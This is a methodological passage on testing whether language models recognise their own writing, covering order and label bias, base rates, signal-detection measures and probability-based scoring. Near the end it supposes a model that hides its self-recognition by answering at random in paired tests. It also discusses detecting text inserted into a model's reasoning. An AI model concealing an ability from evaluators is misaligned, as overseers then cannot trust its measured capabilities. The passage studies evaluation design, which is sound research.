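Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs contain an obvious cue, such as unusual formatting, and the evaluator picks its own text in both orders. In the other 80, it always picks the first text. Its accuracy averaged over both orders is 60%, but discarding the pairs where its choice of text changes with the order raises it to 100%. The higher figure describes only the 20 easy pairs. A stronger position bias can therefore make an evaluator look better, because more of the difficult pairs are discarded.

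Discarding answers that change with the order of the texts also loses information about what the evaluator noticed. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare original designs for machine learning studies with versions containing a methodological flaw, and examined cases where a model chose the original in only one order. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92.0% of these cases, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. Many of the inconsistent answers were therefore based on a real difference between the texts. An evaluator in a self-recognition test could likewise detect its own style and still change its answer when the order is swapped.

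*FormalRewardBench* presents each pair in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. An evaluator that tosses a coin for each answer therefore scores 25%, and one that always picks the first text scores 0%. A score of 30% could be above chance, but because it is below 50%, readers might mistake it for a preference for other models' texts.

Modelling position bias keeps every pair and puts evaluators on the same scale. *BayesJudge* (2026) uses the swapped pairs to estimate a position term for each judge, which is negative when the judge favours the second text. The term was −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Żatuchin also recommends modelling the pull towards 50% rather than removing the pairs in which position decided the choice.

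Using a single number for each evaluator's order bias is often wrong, because the bias can vary with the texts being compared. In Brocai and Becker's tests, 97% of GPT-5.4 mini's reversals favoured the first text when the question was about the readability of school texts, but only 3% did when it was about student essays. The direction of the bias can also depend on quality. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o mini favoured the first of two CVs when both candidates were in the top quality tier, and the second when both were in any of the bottom three tiers. Researchers should therefore estimate the bias separately for each kind of text and each comparison model, and preferably for short and long texts too.

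Token probabilities can also be used to estimate the bias for each pair. Suppose an evaluator gives "1" a probability of 0.999 when its own text is first and 0.996 when its own text is second. It picks the first text both times, and the average probability for its own text is 50.2%. But the log-odds of choosing the first text are 6.9 and 5.5, and half the difference between them, d, is about 0.7. Without the bias, the evaluator would give its own text a probability of 67%.

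A simpler scoring method counts a pair as correct if "1" becomes more likely when the evaluator's own text moves to the first slot. This removes any bias that is the same in both orders, and an evaluator that can't tell the texts apart scores 50%. But when the probabilities are very close to 1, small rounding errors can change the result.

Written answers don't allow this. If an evaluator writes "1" every time, its log-odds are positive infinity in one order and negative infinity in the other, so d can't be calculated. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about very strong position bias, which makes the average 50% whatever the evaluator's underlying preference. In that case the test couldn't measure recognition, so its result isn't evidence that the evaluator had none.

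Practical problems can spoil all three remedies. Żatuchin found that GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run of a comparison and 49% of the time in another run on the same day. In one comparison, the number of unusable answers also rose from 22 to 142 between runs. Researchers should run both orders together, calculate accuracy separately for each order and report how many answers they excluded from each. Otherwise, an evaluator that refuses to answer more often in one order than in the other will unbalance the test.

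### Separating position from label

Swapping the two texts usually doesn't change the order of their labels. In the paired prompts of St. Amand and colleagues, for example, "Response 1" always comes before "Response 2". An evaluator that nearly always answers "1" may favour the first position or the digit 1, and swapping the texts can't distinguish the two.

A two-by-two design varies the position and the label independently. Let p be the preference for the first position and l the preference for the label "1", both in log-odds. The evaluator's log-odds of choosing its own text are then:

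| | Own text has label "1" | Own text has label "2" |
|---|---|---|
| **Own text first** | d + p + l | d + p − l |
| **Own text second** | d − p + l | d − p − l |

The average of all four cells is d. Half the difference between the row averages is p, and half the difference between the column averages is l. The usual swap covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so it measures the combined bias b = p + l. If an evaluator prefers the first position but the label "2", the two biases can cancel and go undetected in the usual test.

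*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) compares three ways of rearranging the answer options in exam questions. The first reverses the labels while the options stay in place, the second moves each option together with its label, and the third moves the options while the labels stay in place. The third is the usual swap, which changes both the position and the label of each text.

Evidence is mixed on whether position or label bias is stronger. *GYROval* (2026) reviews work in which a preference for certain labels outweighs position, but describes the direction of the bias as disputed. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024), position affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than the label did, and both tended to choose the later option, while GPT-4o was affected more by the label.

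Neutral labels don't reliably remove label bias. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order, but the models still preferred some symbols to others. Listing "Response 2" before "Response 1" could also confuse a weak evaluator and lower d. The usual swap is normally enough for estimating recognition, because it cancels position and label bias together. The two-by-two design helps find out why the bias is so strong and choose a format that reduces it.

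A fixed answer can also look like sensitivity to order. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) showed models pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, then swapped their order. Two small base models seemed to decide entirely by position. In the logs, however, one answered "Yes" to essentially every item and the other "No", so after each swap the same answer selected the other sentence. A question such as "Did you write the first text?" would have the same problem, and changing it to "Did you write the second text?" would expose a preference for "Yes".

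The individual format has no order of texts, but label bias can still affect it. St. Amand and colleagues asked evaluators to answer with a digit and showed each text twice, once with "1" meaning that the text was the evaluator's own and once with "2" meaning that. An evaluator that always writes "1" therefore claims each text once and rejects it once. This separates a preference for a digit from a tendency to claim texts, which affects both versions in the same direction. However, the prompt always explained the digit for "own" first, so a tendency to choose the first option mentioned would still look like a tendency to claim texts.

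Ackerman and Panickssery took similar care when they looked for the internal activity connected with claiming authorship. They used four versions of a question with the answers A and B, such as "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it". A meant that the model was the author in two versions, and B did in the other two. They always listed A first because the model could otherwise get confused. The model answered about 68% of these prompts correctly.

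Without this balancing, the difference in activity between claimed and rejected texts could have been just the difference between preparing to write "A" and preparing to write "B". Ackerman and Panickssery also used unrelated prompts to measure the activity associated with writing "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No" and various pronouns, and removed that activity from their result. This makes it less likely that the effect they found was a preference for an answer symbol.

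### Choosing among three or more texts

Adding more texts lowers the chance level and also gives the evaluator more ways to be wrong. Davidson and colleagues' statistical model, introduced in the first section, makes the results comparable. With n texts, the expected accuracy of an evaluator whose own text has a mean score of X, against 0 for the comparison texts, is

accuracy = ∫ φ(z − X) × Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

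where φ is the standard normal density. For each possible score z of the evaluator's own text, the formula multiplies the density at that score by the probability that all n − 1 comparison texts score lower. With two texts it simplifies to the earlier formula, Φ(X/√2). An evaluator with X = 1 therefore scores 76% with two texts, 63% with three and 49% with five, while guessing would earn 50%, 33% and 20%. To compare results, researchers find the X that matches each observed accuracy and convert it to the two-text scale.

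The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and that adding a text doesn't change the scores of the others. Similar comparison texts violate independence. If the four comparison texts came from closely related models and always received the same score, the evaluator would in effect be choosing between two texts, and X = 1 would give 76% instead of 49%. The calculation also assumes that each comparison text has a mean score of 0, which won't be true of a much better text.

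Davidson and colleagues found that the model fitted many evaluators reasonably well, since each evaluator's converted scores for two, three and five answers were close together. When given more answers, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better than their two-answer scores predicted, while GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B did worse.

They also checked whether adding a third answer changed how evaluators ranked the other two. Across the ten evaluators, clear choices between two answers agreed with clear choices among three in 985 cases and contradicted them in 18. This supports the model, but the check included only answers that an evaluator favoured consistently across orders. Like discarding reversed pairs, this excludes the close comparisons where the model is most likely to fail.

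Position bias distorts the conversion too. Davidson and colleagues model it by adding β to the score of whichever text is in the favoured position. With two texts, the evaluator picks its own with probability Φ((X + β)/√2) when it is in that position and Φ((X − β)/√2) when it isn't. If X = 1 and β = 3, these probabilities are 99.8% and 7.9%, which average 54%. Converting 54% back without allowing for the bias gives an X of only 0.14. Since the bias can also change with the number of options, as it did for Gemini 1.0 Pro, a difference between two-text and five-text results may not reflect any difference in recognition.

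Balancing the order takes more prompts as texts are added. Two texts have two possible orders, three have six and five have 120. Davidson and colleagues used 30 random orders per question for the larger sets. Rotating the list so that each text appears once in every position takes only five prompts for five texts. Rotation leaves most texts next to the same neighbours, so starting from a different random order for each question helps. Reporting accuracy separately for each position of the evaluator's own text shows whether an overall score of 49% comes from similar accuracy in every position or from near-perfect accuracy in one or two favoured positions.

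## Yes/no questions: base rates and readiness to claim authorship

A yes/no question about a single text avoids the order effects of a paired test, but the score depends on how many of the texts the evaluator wrote and how readily it claims authorship. Both factors matter for the main negative result on self-recognition, which comes from a 2025 study of ten models by Bai and colleagues.

Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts such as a request to explain the importance of renewable energy. It then read all 1,000 texts of each length and said whether it had generated each one. Because each model had written only a tenth of the texts, the base rate was 10%, and answering "no" every time would have scored 90%.

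Most models scored lower than that. Mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts (range 47.9% to 90.0%) and 72.3% on the long ones (range 11.4% to 90.0%). Bai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail to recognise themselves.

The models made opposite errors. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost never claimed a text, so their hit rates were close to zero. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts. It also called itself Claude half the time when asked "Who are you?", so it may have lacked a clear identity on which to base its claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash said "no" to most of the short texts but "yes" to most of the long ones.

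Gemini's switch explains much of the drop in mean accuracy on the long texts. The lowest score, 11.4%, must be Gemini's, because an evaluator can only score that low by claiming at least 87% of the other models' texts as its own. Gemini scored between 47.9% and 90.0% on the short texts, so its fall accounts for 3.7 to 7.9 points of the 9.8-point drop in the mean. The drop is therefore weak evidence that models find their own longer texts harder to recognise.

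### Falling below the 90% baseline

When only 10% of the texts are its own, an evaluator can recognise its own writing and still score well below the 90% it would get by always answering "no". Suppose it claims 80% of its own texts and 25% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 75%, or 75.5%. But it claims its own texts more than three times as often as the others, and its balanced accuracy, the average of 80% and 75%, is 77.5%.

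The 90% baseline is hard to beat. With a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, accuracy is 0.1H + 0.9(1 − F), which exceeds 0.9 only if H is more than nine times F. An evaluator that claims 80% of its own texts must therefore claim fewer than 8.9% of the others. Nearly equal hit and false-alarm rates would be evidence that an evaluator cannot recognise its own texts, whatever its accuracy.

Readers can work out both rates if a study reports accuracy and the share of texts the evaluator claimed (its yes-rate). For a 10% base rate,

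hit rate = 5 × (accuracy + yes-rate − 90%)

In the example, the yes-rate is 30.5%, and the formula recovers the hit rate of 80%. An error of one percentage point in either input changes the result by five points, so it is much better for studies to publish the hit and false-alarm rates directly.

Gemini's accuracy of 11.4% on the long texts is enough on its own to show that its balanced accuracy was at most 51%. But the lowest-scoring evaluator's accuracy of 47.9% on the short texts is compatible with a balanced accuracy anywhere from 27% to 71%.

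### F1 and its baselines

Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which don't reward an evaluator for correctly rejecting other models' texts. F1 combines the hit rate with *precision*, the share of the claimed texts that the evaluator really wrote:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Every model's F1 was below 30%. Bai and colleagues compare these scores with 10% for random guessing, but a random guesser's F1 depends on how often it answers "yes". If it claims a share q of the texts, its precision is 10% and its hit rate is q, so its F1 is 0.2q / (q + 0.1). That is 10% for a guesser that claims one text in ten, 16.7% for one that claims half, and 18.2% for one that claims them all.

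GLM, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini had some of the higher F1 scores, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the models claiming large parts of the data regardless of author. However, indiscriminate claiming can explain an F1 of at most 18.2%. A score below 30% also doesn't show that a model cannot recognise its own texts, since the evaluator with 47.9% accuracy would have had an F1 of only 27.7% even if it had claimed every text it wrote.

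The study says that four models had high precision because they almost always said "no", but a guesser's precision is 10% however rarely it says "yes". If most of the few texts these models claimed really were their own, that would be evidence of recognition, though weak evidence because they claimed so few.

### Naming one author out of ten

In the second task, the evaluators picked each text's author from a list of the ten models. They chose a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although these four models had written only 40% of the texts. This limited their accuracy on the long texts to at most 42.3%, because they could be right only about the 40% written by those four models and the 2.3% for which they chose another model.

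They did so for 10.3% of the short texts and 10.9% of the long ones. (The paper reverses the two figures in one passage, but its confidence intervals and significance tests fit this order.) The tests found neither figure significantly above 10%, but they assume 1,000 answers per length. Ten evaluators judging 1,000 texts each give 10,000 answers. If those were independent, 10.9% would be significantly above chance, with a p-value of about 0.003, but ten answers about the same text aren't independent, so this calculation probably overstates the evidence. The evaluators beat guessing by less than one percentage point at either length.

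Five models named themselves at least once on the short texts, and four did on the long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, which guarantees a score of exactly 10%. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed its own name on the list as fake because it had no record of such a model being released. A model that does this can't name itself, however well it recognises its own writing. A low score may therefore reflect a model's information about model names, or its bias towards certain names, as well as its ability to recognise text.

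### Separating ability from readiness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes/no judgments, measures ability and readiness separately. The measure of ability is d′ ("d-prime"), which is the same quantity as X in the statistical model from the first section:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the evaluator that claims 80% of its own texts and 25% of the others, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.67), or about 1.52.

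The measure of readiness is the *criterion*, c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion c is the position of the evaluator's threshold relative to the midpoint between the average scores of its own texts and other texts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same measures to when language models decide to act, describes a positive c as conservative. In a self-recognition test, a positive c means that the evaluator leans towards denying authorship. In the example, c is −0.08, which is almost neutral.

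Each row of the table describes an evaluator with the same ability (d′ = 1.52) but a different threshold. The accuracy and F1 columns assume that the evaluator wrote 10% of the texts.

| Readiness to claim | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | F1 of a guesser with the same yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 2.40 | 5% | 0.08% | 90.4% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
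| Best for accuracy on this mix | 1.45 | 24% | 1.4% | 91.2% | 61.6% | 35.8% | 5.4% |
| Almost neutral | −0.08 | 80% | 25% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 39.5% | 15.1% |
| Nearly always for its own texts | −1.30 | 98% | 70% | 36.4% | 63.8% | 23.6% | 17.6% |

Even with the best possible threshold, this evaluator is only 1.2 points more accurate than a constant "no", so ordinary accuracy barely reflects its considerable ability. The version that says "yes" least often has an F1 of 9.5%. This is just below the 10% that Bai and colleagues treat as random, but a random guesser that said "yes" equally rarely would score 1.1%.

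The d′ calculation becomes unreliable when an evaluator gives almost the same answer every time. If either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, d′ is infinite or undefined. The log-linear correction, a common remedy, adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of texts, separately for own and other texts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses this correction in a study of which requests models refuse.

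The correction makes d′ finite, but the estimate is still imprecise. An evaluator that claims 2 of its own 100 texts and 2 of the 900 others has a corrected d′ of 0.81. If it claims 10 of the others instead, its d′ falls to 0.30. Changing eight answers out of 1,000 therefore lowers the estimate from fair ability to slight. For models that say "no" as often as GPT-5 and Grok 4 did, this test can't give a useful estimate of ability, high or low.

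The formula for d′ also assumes that the scores of own and comparison texts are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads when models distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with ratios between 0.52 and 0.84 rather than 1. If the ratio in a self-recognition test were 0.6, the evaluator with rates of 80% and 25% would have a d′ of 2.18 after raising its threshold until it claimed only 1% of the other texts, and 0.73 after lowering it until it claimed 90% of them. A d′ from a single pair of rates is therefore a rough guide when the evaluator is strongly biased, and measuring the rates at several thresholds is safer.

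### The expected gap between pairs and single texts

The same ability gives a higher score on pairs than on single texts. Under the statistical model in the first section, accuracy is Φ(d′/√2) on pairs and at most Φ(d′/2) on single texts, so a d′ of 1.52 gives 86% on pairs and at most 78% on single texts. An eight-point gap between the two formats is therefore not evidence that the evaluator uses different cues in each.

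The table applies this conversion to the accuracies that St. Amand and colleagues estimated for quoted text, against a generator of equal general strength. The expected score on single texts assumes that the evaluator's threshold is halfway between the two averages.

| Evaluator | Pairs | Single texts, expected | Single texts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 68.3% | 51.4% |
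| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 66.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.0% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 52.1% | 60.1% |
| Average of 23 evaluators | 59.9% | 57.0% | 54.0% |

On average, the arithmetic explains about half of the gap, 2.9 points out of 5.9. Badly placed thresholds could explain the rest. For example, an evaluator of average ability would score 54% on single texts if it claimed 19% of its own texts and 11% of the others. A threshold could explain Gemini's result only if it were far more extreme, so that Gemini claimed only about 3% of its own texts or rejected only about 3% of the others. When judging pairs, Gemini may also have relied on a cue that was less useful for single texts, such as which answer was better.

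The arithmetic can't explain why six of the 23 evaluators, including GPT-4.1, did better on single texts than on pairs. St. Amand and colleagues attribute most such cases to biases that affect the two formats differently. The quality heuristic can push a weak model's score on pairs well below 50%, while a model that always gives the same answer on single texts scores 50%. This doesn't explain GPT-4.1's 60.1% on single texts, and they found no clear confound behind its improvement on chat replies. Position bias might have lowered its score on pairs.

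### Attribution bias and how to correct for it

*Attribution bias* is a tendency to claim, or to disclaim, nearly every text regardless of who wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues found it in all three of their evaluators when they showed each model one summary at a time. GPT-4 was extremely unlikely to claim any summary, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim summaries by anyone. Yet only GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others' with more than trivial accuracy.

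Their scoring may have helped GPT-4, however. They divided an evaluator's confidence that it wrote its own summary by the sum of that confidence and its confidence that it wrote the comparison summary. An evaluator with confidences of 3% and 1% scores 75%, while one with confidences of 99% and 97% scores 50.5%, although in both cases the odds of claiming its own summary are about three times the odds of claiming the other. Part of GPT-4's lead on single summaries could therefore be due to its low confidence that it wrote any given summary.

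St. Amand and colleagues correct for attribution bias by using balanced accuracy, which stops a constant answer from scoring above 50%. But a capable model that is very reluctant to claim authorship can still score only 52.5%, as in the table of thresholds.

This study tested three of the same models as Bai and colleagues, but with balanced scores, a clearer question and a stated base rate. On single texts, again at equal strength, GPT-4.1 scored 60.1%, GPT-4.1 mini 51.7% and Kimi K2 49.9%. So the 2025 study's test was too weak to support its conclusion, but the better test found little hidden ability in GPT-4.1 mini or Kimi K2.

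Balanced accuracy needs a different reading when it combines a low hit rate with no false alarms. Wang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at detecting text that someone had inserted into its reasoning. The model disowned inserted text about 35% of the time (hits) and never disowned its own text (false alarms), so its score is the average of 35% and 100%.

Another model could get the same 67.6% by disowning 85% of the inserted texts and 50% of the genuine ones, but its d′ would be only about 1.0 and its answers would be much less useful. With the log-linear correction, Opus 4.5's d′ would be about 2.2 if it had judged 100 genuine texts without an error, and about 2.8 if it had judged 650. When Opus 4.5 disowned a text, it was almost certainly right, but its failure to disown one was only weak evidence that it had written the text.

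A hit rate can't show that a model recognises its own outputs without a false-alarm rate to compare it with. Wang and colleagues gave models conversations in which the assistant appeared to have taken harmful actions, and asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these conversations. But the researchers had no comparable harmful conversations that the model had produced itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. It might have disowned the conversations because the behaviour was harmful, whether or not it could tell who wrote them.

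### Telling the evaluator the base rate

A model that isn't told what share of the test texts it wrote has to assume a base rate. Outside a test, people show a model text from many sources, and any particular model wrote only a small share of it. It is then sensible for the model to say "no" unless the evidence is strong, and this would produce a high criterion even if the model recognised its own style well.

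The correct answer for the same text can depend on the base rate. Suppose the evaluator is three times as likely as the other sources to produce a given passage. If half the texts are the evaluator's own, the probability that it wrote the passage is 75%, and it should answer "yes". If only a tenth are its own, the odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so the probability is 25% and it should answer "no".

Bai and colleagues didn't state the base rate. Their hint listed ten possible authors, which at most implies a rate of one in ten. Davidson and colleagues' published yes/no prompt doesn't give a base rate either. St. Amand and colleagues told the evaluator that they had drawn the text from a set of responses, half of which it had produced.

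Models don't necessarily use stated base rates well. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six families of open models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. The task was to detect AI text rather than to recognise the model's own, but the arithmetic is the same. An ideal judge would raise its log-odds for "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, when the stated share rose from 20% to 80%. The base models raised theirs by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with shifts between 3.67 and 10.93.

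The size of the shift also depended on the wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the share of human texts first. Telling an evaluator that it wrote 10% of the texts may therefore make it reject almost everything, and small changes to the sentence could affect the yes-rate.

Stating a base rate mainly changed the models' readiness to answer "AI", not their ability to tell the texts apart. Raising the stated share of AI texts moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of Laubrock's 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Ability changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Instructions seem to have a similar effect on refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that system prompts affected how readily models refuse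 more than how well they distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones.

A researcher can show the evaluator equal numbers of its own texts and comparison texts, tell it the proportion, and report the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately. If the evaluator still gives almost the same answer every time, the researcher can repeat the test with other mixes, such as 20% and 80% its own texts, telling the evaluator the true proportion each time and reporting both rates for each mix. If the hit rate is clearly above the false-alarm rate in every mix, differences in readiness to claim authorship can't explain the result.

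Weighting the scores afterwards only partly substitutes for changing the mix. It removes the advantage of always answering "no", but it doesn't undo any effect the expected mix had on the evaluator's answers. A test with 100 own texts and 900 others also measures the hit rate much less precisely than the false-alarm rate. With the example's hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 25%, the standard errors would be 4.0 and 1.4 percentage points.

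### A trained reluctance to claim authorship

Developers may also have trained their models not to claim texts. Bai and colleagues suggest that companies might have suppressed self-recognition so that models don't appear self-aware, but they offer no direct evidence. A more ordinary explanation is that developers train models not to assert things they can't verify, which would fit GPT-5's stated unwillingness to claim authorship without certainty.

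A model can have a low hit rate and still be good at telling AI text from human text. In a pilot, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages were written by a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, under instructions to make them sound natural. Under each of five prompts, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Opus at most 14%. But Opus also rated its confidence, and by these ratings a randomly chosen AI message was more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Opus could therefore distinguish the messages to some extent, but its threshold for answering "AI" was too high for most of this ability to show in its yes/no answers.

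Other evidence suggests that training can change more than the threshold. In Laubrock's main experiment, post-training lowered the models' sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average, whereas reluctance to answer "AI" alone would have left it unchanged. Simple classifiers could still identify the texts' authorship from the models' internal activity. Laubrock also found that adding only about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to a model's training improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made them systematically wrong on chat messages.

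The comparison of Llama 3's chat and base models showed that post-training doesn't always make such judgments worse. Ackerman and Panickssery also changed the chat model's readiness to claim authorship by altering its internal activity. It normally claimed about 35% of the texts it hadn't written, but they could raise this to 100% or make it deny every text. At either extreme, the answers contain no information about the model's ability to recognise its own writing.

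Asking a model which of two texts it wrote is a simple check for reluctance. If the model's only problem is that it avoids saying "I wrote this", it should do badly on single texts, but its accuracy on pairs should roughly match its ability to recognise its own writing. Asking in the third person, for example whether Claude wrote a text, also avoids the first-person claim, but this only works if the model knows its own name.

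Neither check would reveal a model that had learned to hide recognition by also choosing at random in paired comparisons, because its answers would look the same as those of a model that couldn't recognise its own text. Evidence from inside the model can help. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 open models and found an internal marker of their own messages in 13 of them. Six of those 13 didn't recognise their messages when asked, and no model without the marker did. A "no" from one of these six doesn't mean the information was missing, but the marker alone doesn't show whether training suppressed the answer or the model never learned to use the information.

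## Scoring: answer probabilities, written answers and the model's probability for the text

Once the evaluator has judged the texts, the researcher has to turn its output into a score. The same evaluator judging the same texts can score 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the scoring method. Researchers can score four things, which require different access to the model.

| What the researcher scores | Access needed | What a high score supports |
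|---|---|---|
| The written answer | Any model that accepts questions | The model reports authorship correctly in use |
| The probabilities of the answer tokens | An interface that returns token probabilities | The model's answers depend on authorship, even if it never writes "yes" |
| The model's surprise or uncertainty while reading the text | Probabilities at every position in the text, which usually means having the model itself | The model predicts its own text better, or more confidently |
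| Its internal activity, read by a trained classifier (a *probe*) | The model itself | The internal activity contains information about authorship |

### From answer probabilities to a score

In the pairwise format, Panickssery and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer by the total for the two possible answers, then average over both orders:

pair score = ½ × [P("1") / (P("1") + P("2")) with own text first + P("2") / (P("1") + P("2")) with own text second]

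In the individual format, they compute a confidence for each text and then take the ratio described in the previous section:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

score = confidence in own text / (confidence in own text + confidence in comparison text)

Ackerman and Panickssery instead count how often P(Yes) is higher for the evaluator's own text than for the comparison text.

Suppose P(Yes) is 0.04 for every text the evaluator wrote and 0.01 for every other text, and P(No) is the remainder. If the evaluator always outputs its most probable answer, that answer is "No" every time, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The ratio score is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. Every text the evaluator wrote has a higher P(Yes) than every other text, so the count gives 100%.

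As the previous section showed, the ratio score also changes with how readily the evaluator claims texts as its own. The difference in the log-odds of "Yes" between own and other texts, 1.42 in this example, doesn't, so it better measures how strongly the answers depend on authorship.

Ranking also removes the effect of readiness, but it turns two separate judgments into a comparison. Under the statistical model from the first section, the expected share of correctly ranked pairs is Φ(X/√2), the same as in the pairwise format. Llama 3 8B Instruct's 65.8% on continuations should therefore be compared with scores on pairs. On single texts, the same ability would give a balanced accuracy of only about 61%, even with the best possible threshold.

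The result also depends on which texts the researcher ranks against each other. Ackerman and Panickssery compared two texts written for the same task. Many other studies report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen text of the other, regardless of subject. Suppose P(Yes) is 0.04 for the evaluator's own summary of one article and 0.03 for the comparison summary, and 0.02 and 0.01 for the same two summaries of a second article. Ranking the summaries within each article gives an accuracy of 100%, but the AUROC is 75%, because the evaluator's own summary of the second article scores below the comparison summary of the first.

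Different kinds of evaluator can also have the same average confidence. An average of 0.55 on pairs can come from an evaluator with a weak but consistent preference, which gives its own text a probability of 0.55 every time and so always chooses correctly. It can also come from an evaluator that is always certain but is right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Reporting the share of correct choices next to the average confidence distinguishes the two.

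This ambiguity affects the field's best-known figure. Panickssery and colleagues describe GPT-4 as 73.5% accurate, but their method averages confidence scores. If 73.5% is such an average, GPT-4 could in principle have picked the right summary in anywhere from 47% to 100% of cases.

A score near 0.5 for one pair can likewise reflect position bias rather than uncertainty. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own summaries, the models became more confident, and their scores clustered near 0.5 as well as near the extremes. The scores near 0.5 probably come from models confidently choosing one position regardless of which summary was in it.

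### Probability that falls outside the answer tokens

Dividing an answer's probability by the total for all valid answers hides how small that total may be. Suppose an evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0003 and "No" 0.0001, because it is about to write "I have no memory of earlier conversations". Its normalised confidence in "Yes" is 75%, although it is almost certain to give neither answer.

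Comparing P(Yes) without normalising has the opposite problem. Suppose the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are 0.02 and 0.02 after the evaluator's own text, and 0.03 and 0.27 after the comparison text. P(Yes) is higher for the comparison text, but the normalised confidence is 50% for the evaluator's own text and 10% for the comparison text. P(Yes) is low for the evaluator's own text only because the evaluator was likely to begin its answer with some other word.

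Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how the choice between raw and normalised probabilities affects calibration on ordinary benchmarks. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, switching between the two changed the average calibration error by 0.149. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones.

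An answer can also take several forms. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it are different tokens, and models differ in which they use. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants before normalising, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same kind of sum:

confidence = (sum over all forms of "Yes") / (sum over all forms of "Yes" and "No")

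Some companies return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, found that GPT-4o's answer labels were consistently among them. In a self-recognition test, however, "Yes" could fall outside the top 20 if the evaluator is strongly biased towards "No". The researcher then knows only that the probability of "Yes" was no higher than that of the twentieth token. Recording it as zero would create false ties among the texts whose ranking matters. Reporting the number of texts with a missing answer token shows how often this happens, and reporting the total probability of the valid answers shows how much probability went to other tokens.

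### When the first token is not the answer

Token-probability scores usually come from the first token of the reply, which assumes that the model answers immediately. Two studies from 2024 found that this assumption can fail badly. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the option with the most probable first token with the option the model chose in its full reply. On opinion questions, the rate of disagreement ranged from 13.3% for Llama 2 70B to 66.2% for Llama 2 7B.

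Refusals caused many of the mismatches, and opening phrases such as "Sure" caused others. Telling a model to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatches but didn't eliminate them. Including an example in the prompt could make them worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time according to the first-token method, but its written answers were spread much more evenly.

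The mismatch also lowered scores on questions with right answers. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% by first token. A second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap for Gemma 7B, which scored 50.8% on its written answers and 30.2% by first token. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token usually didn't show which option it chose. Reading the third token instead helped only slightly.

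Wang, Hu and colleagues also introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options. Written answers were more stable than first-token answers for the three models with high mismatch rates. For Mistral 7B, whose mismatch rate was only 10.2%, the two were about equally stable. The value of first-token scoring therefore depends on whether the model starts its response with its answer.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two failures that can occur when scoring uses the first token. In misalignment, the model starts with something other than an answer, and in misinterpretation, the first token looks like an answer but isn't one, as in "A possible answer could be C". In a self-recognition test, "No" could likewise be the start of "No doubt I wrote this".

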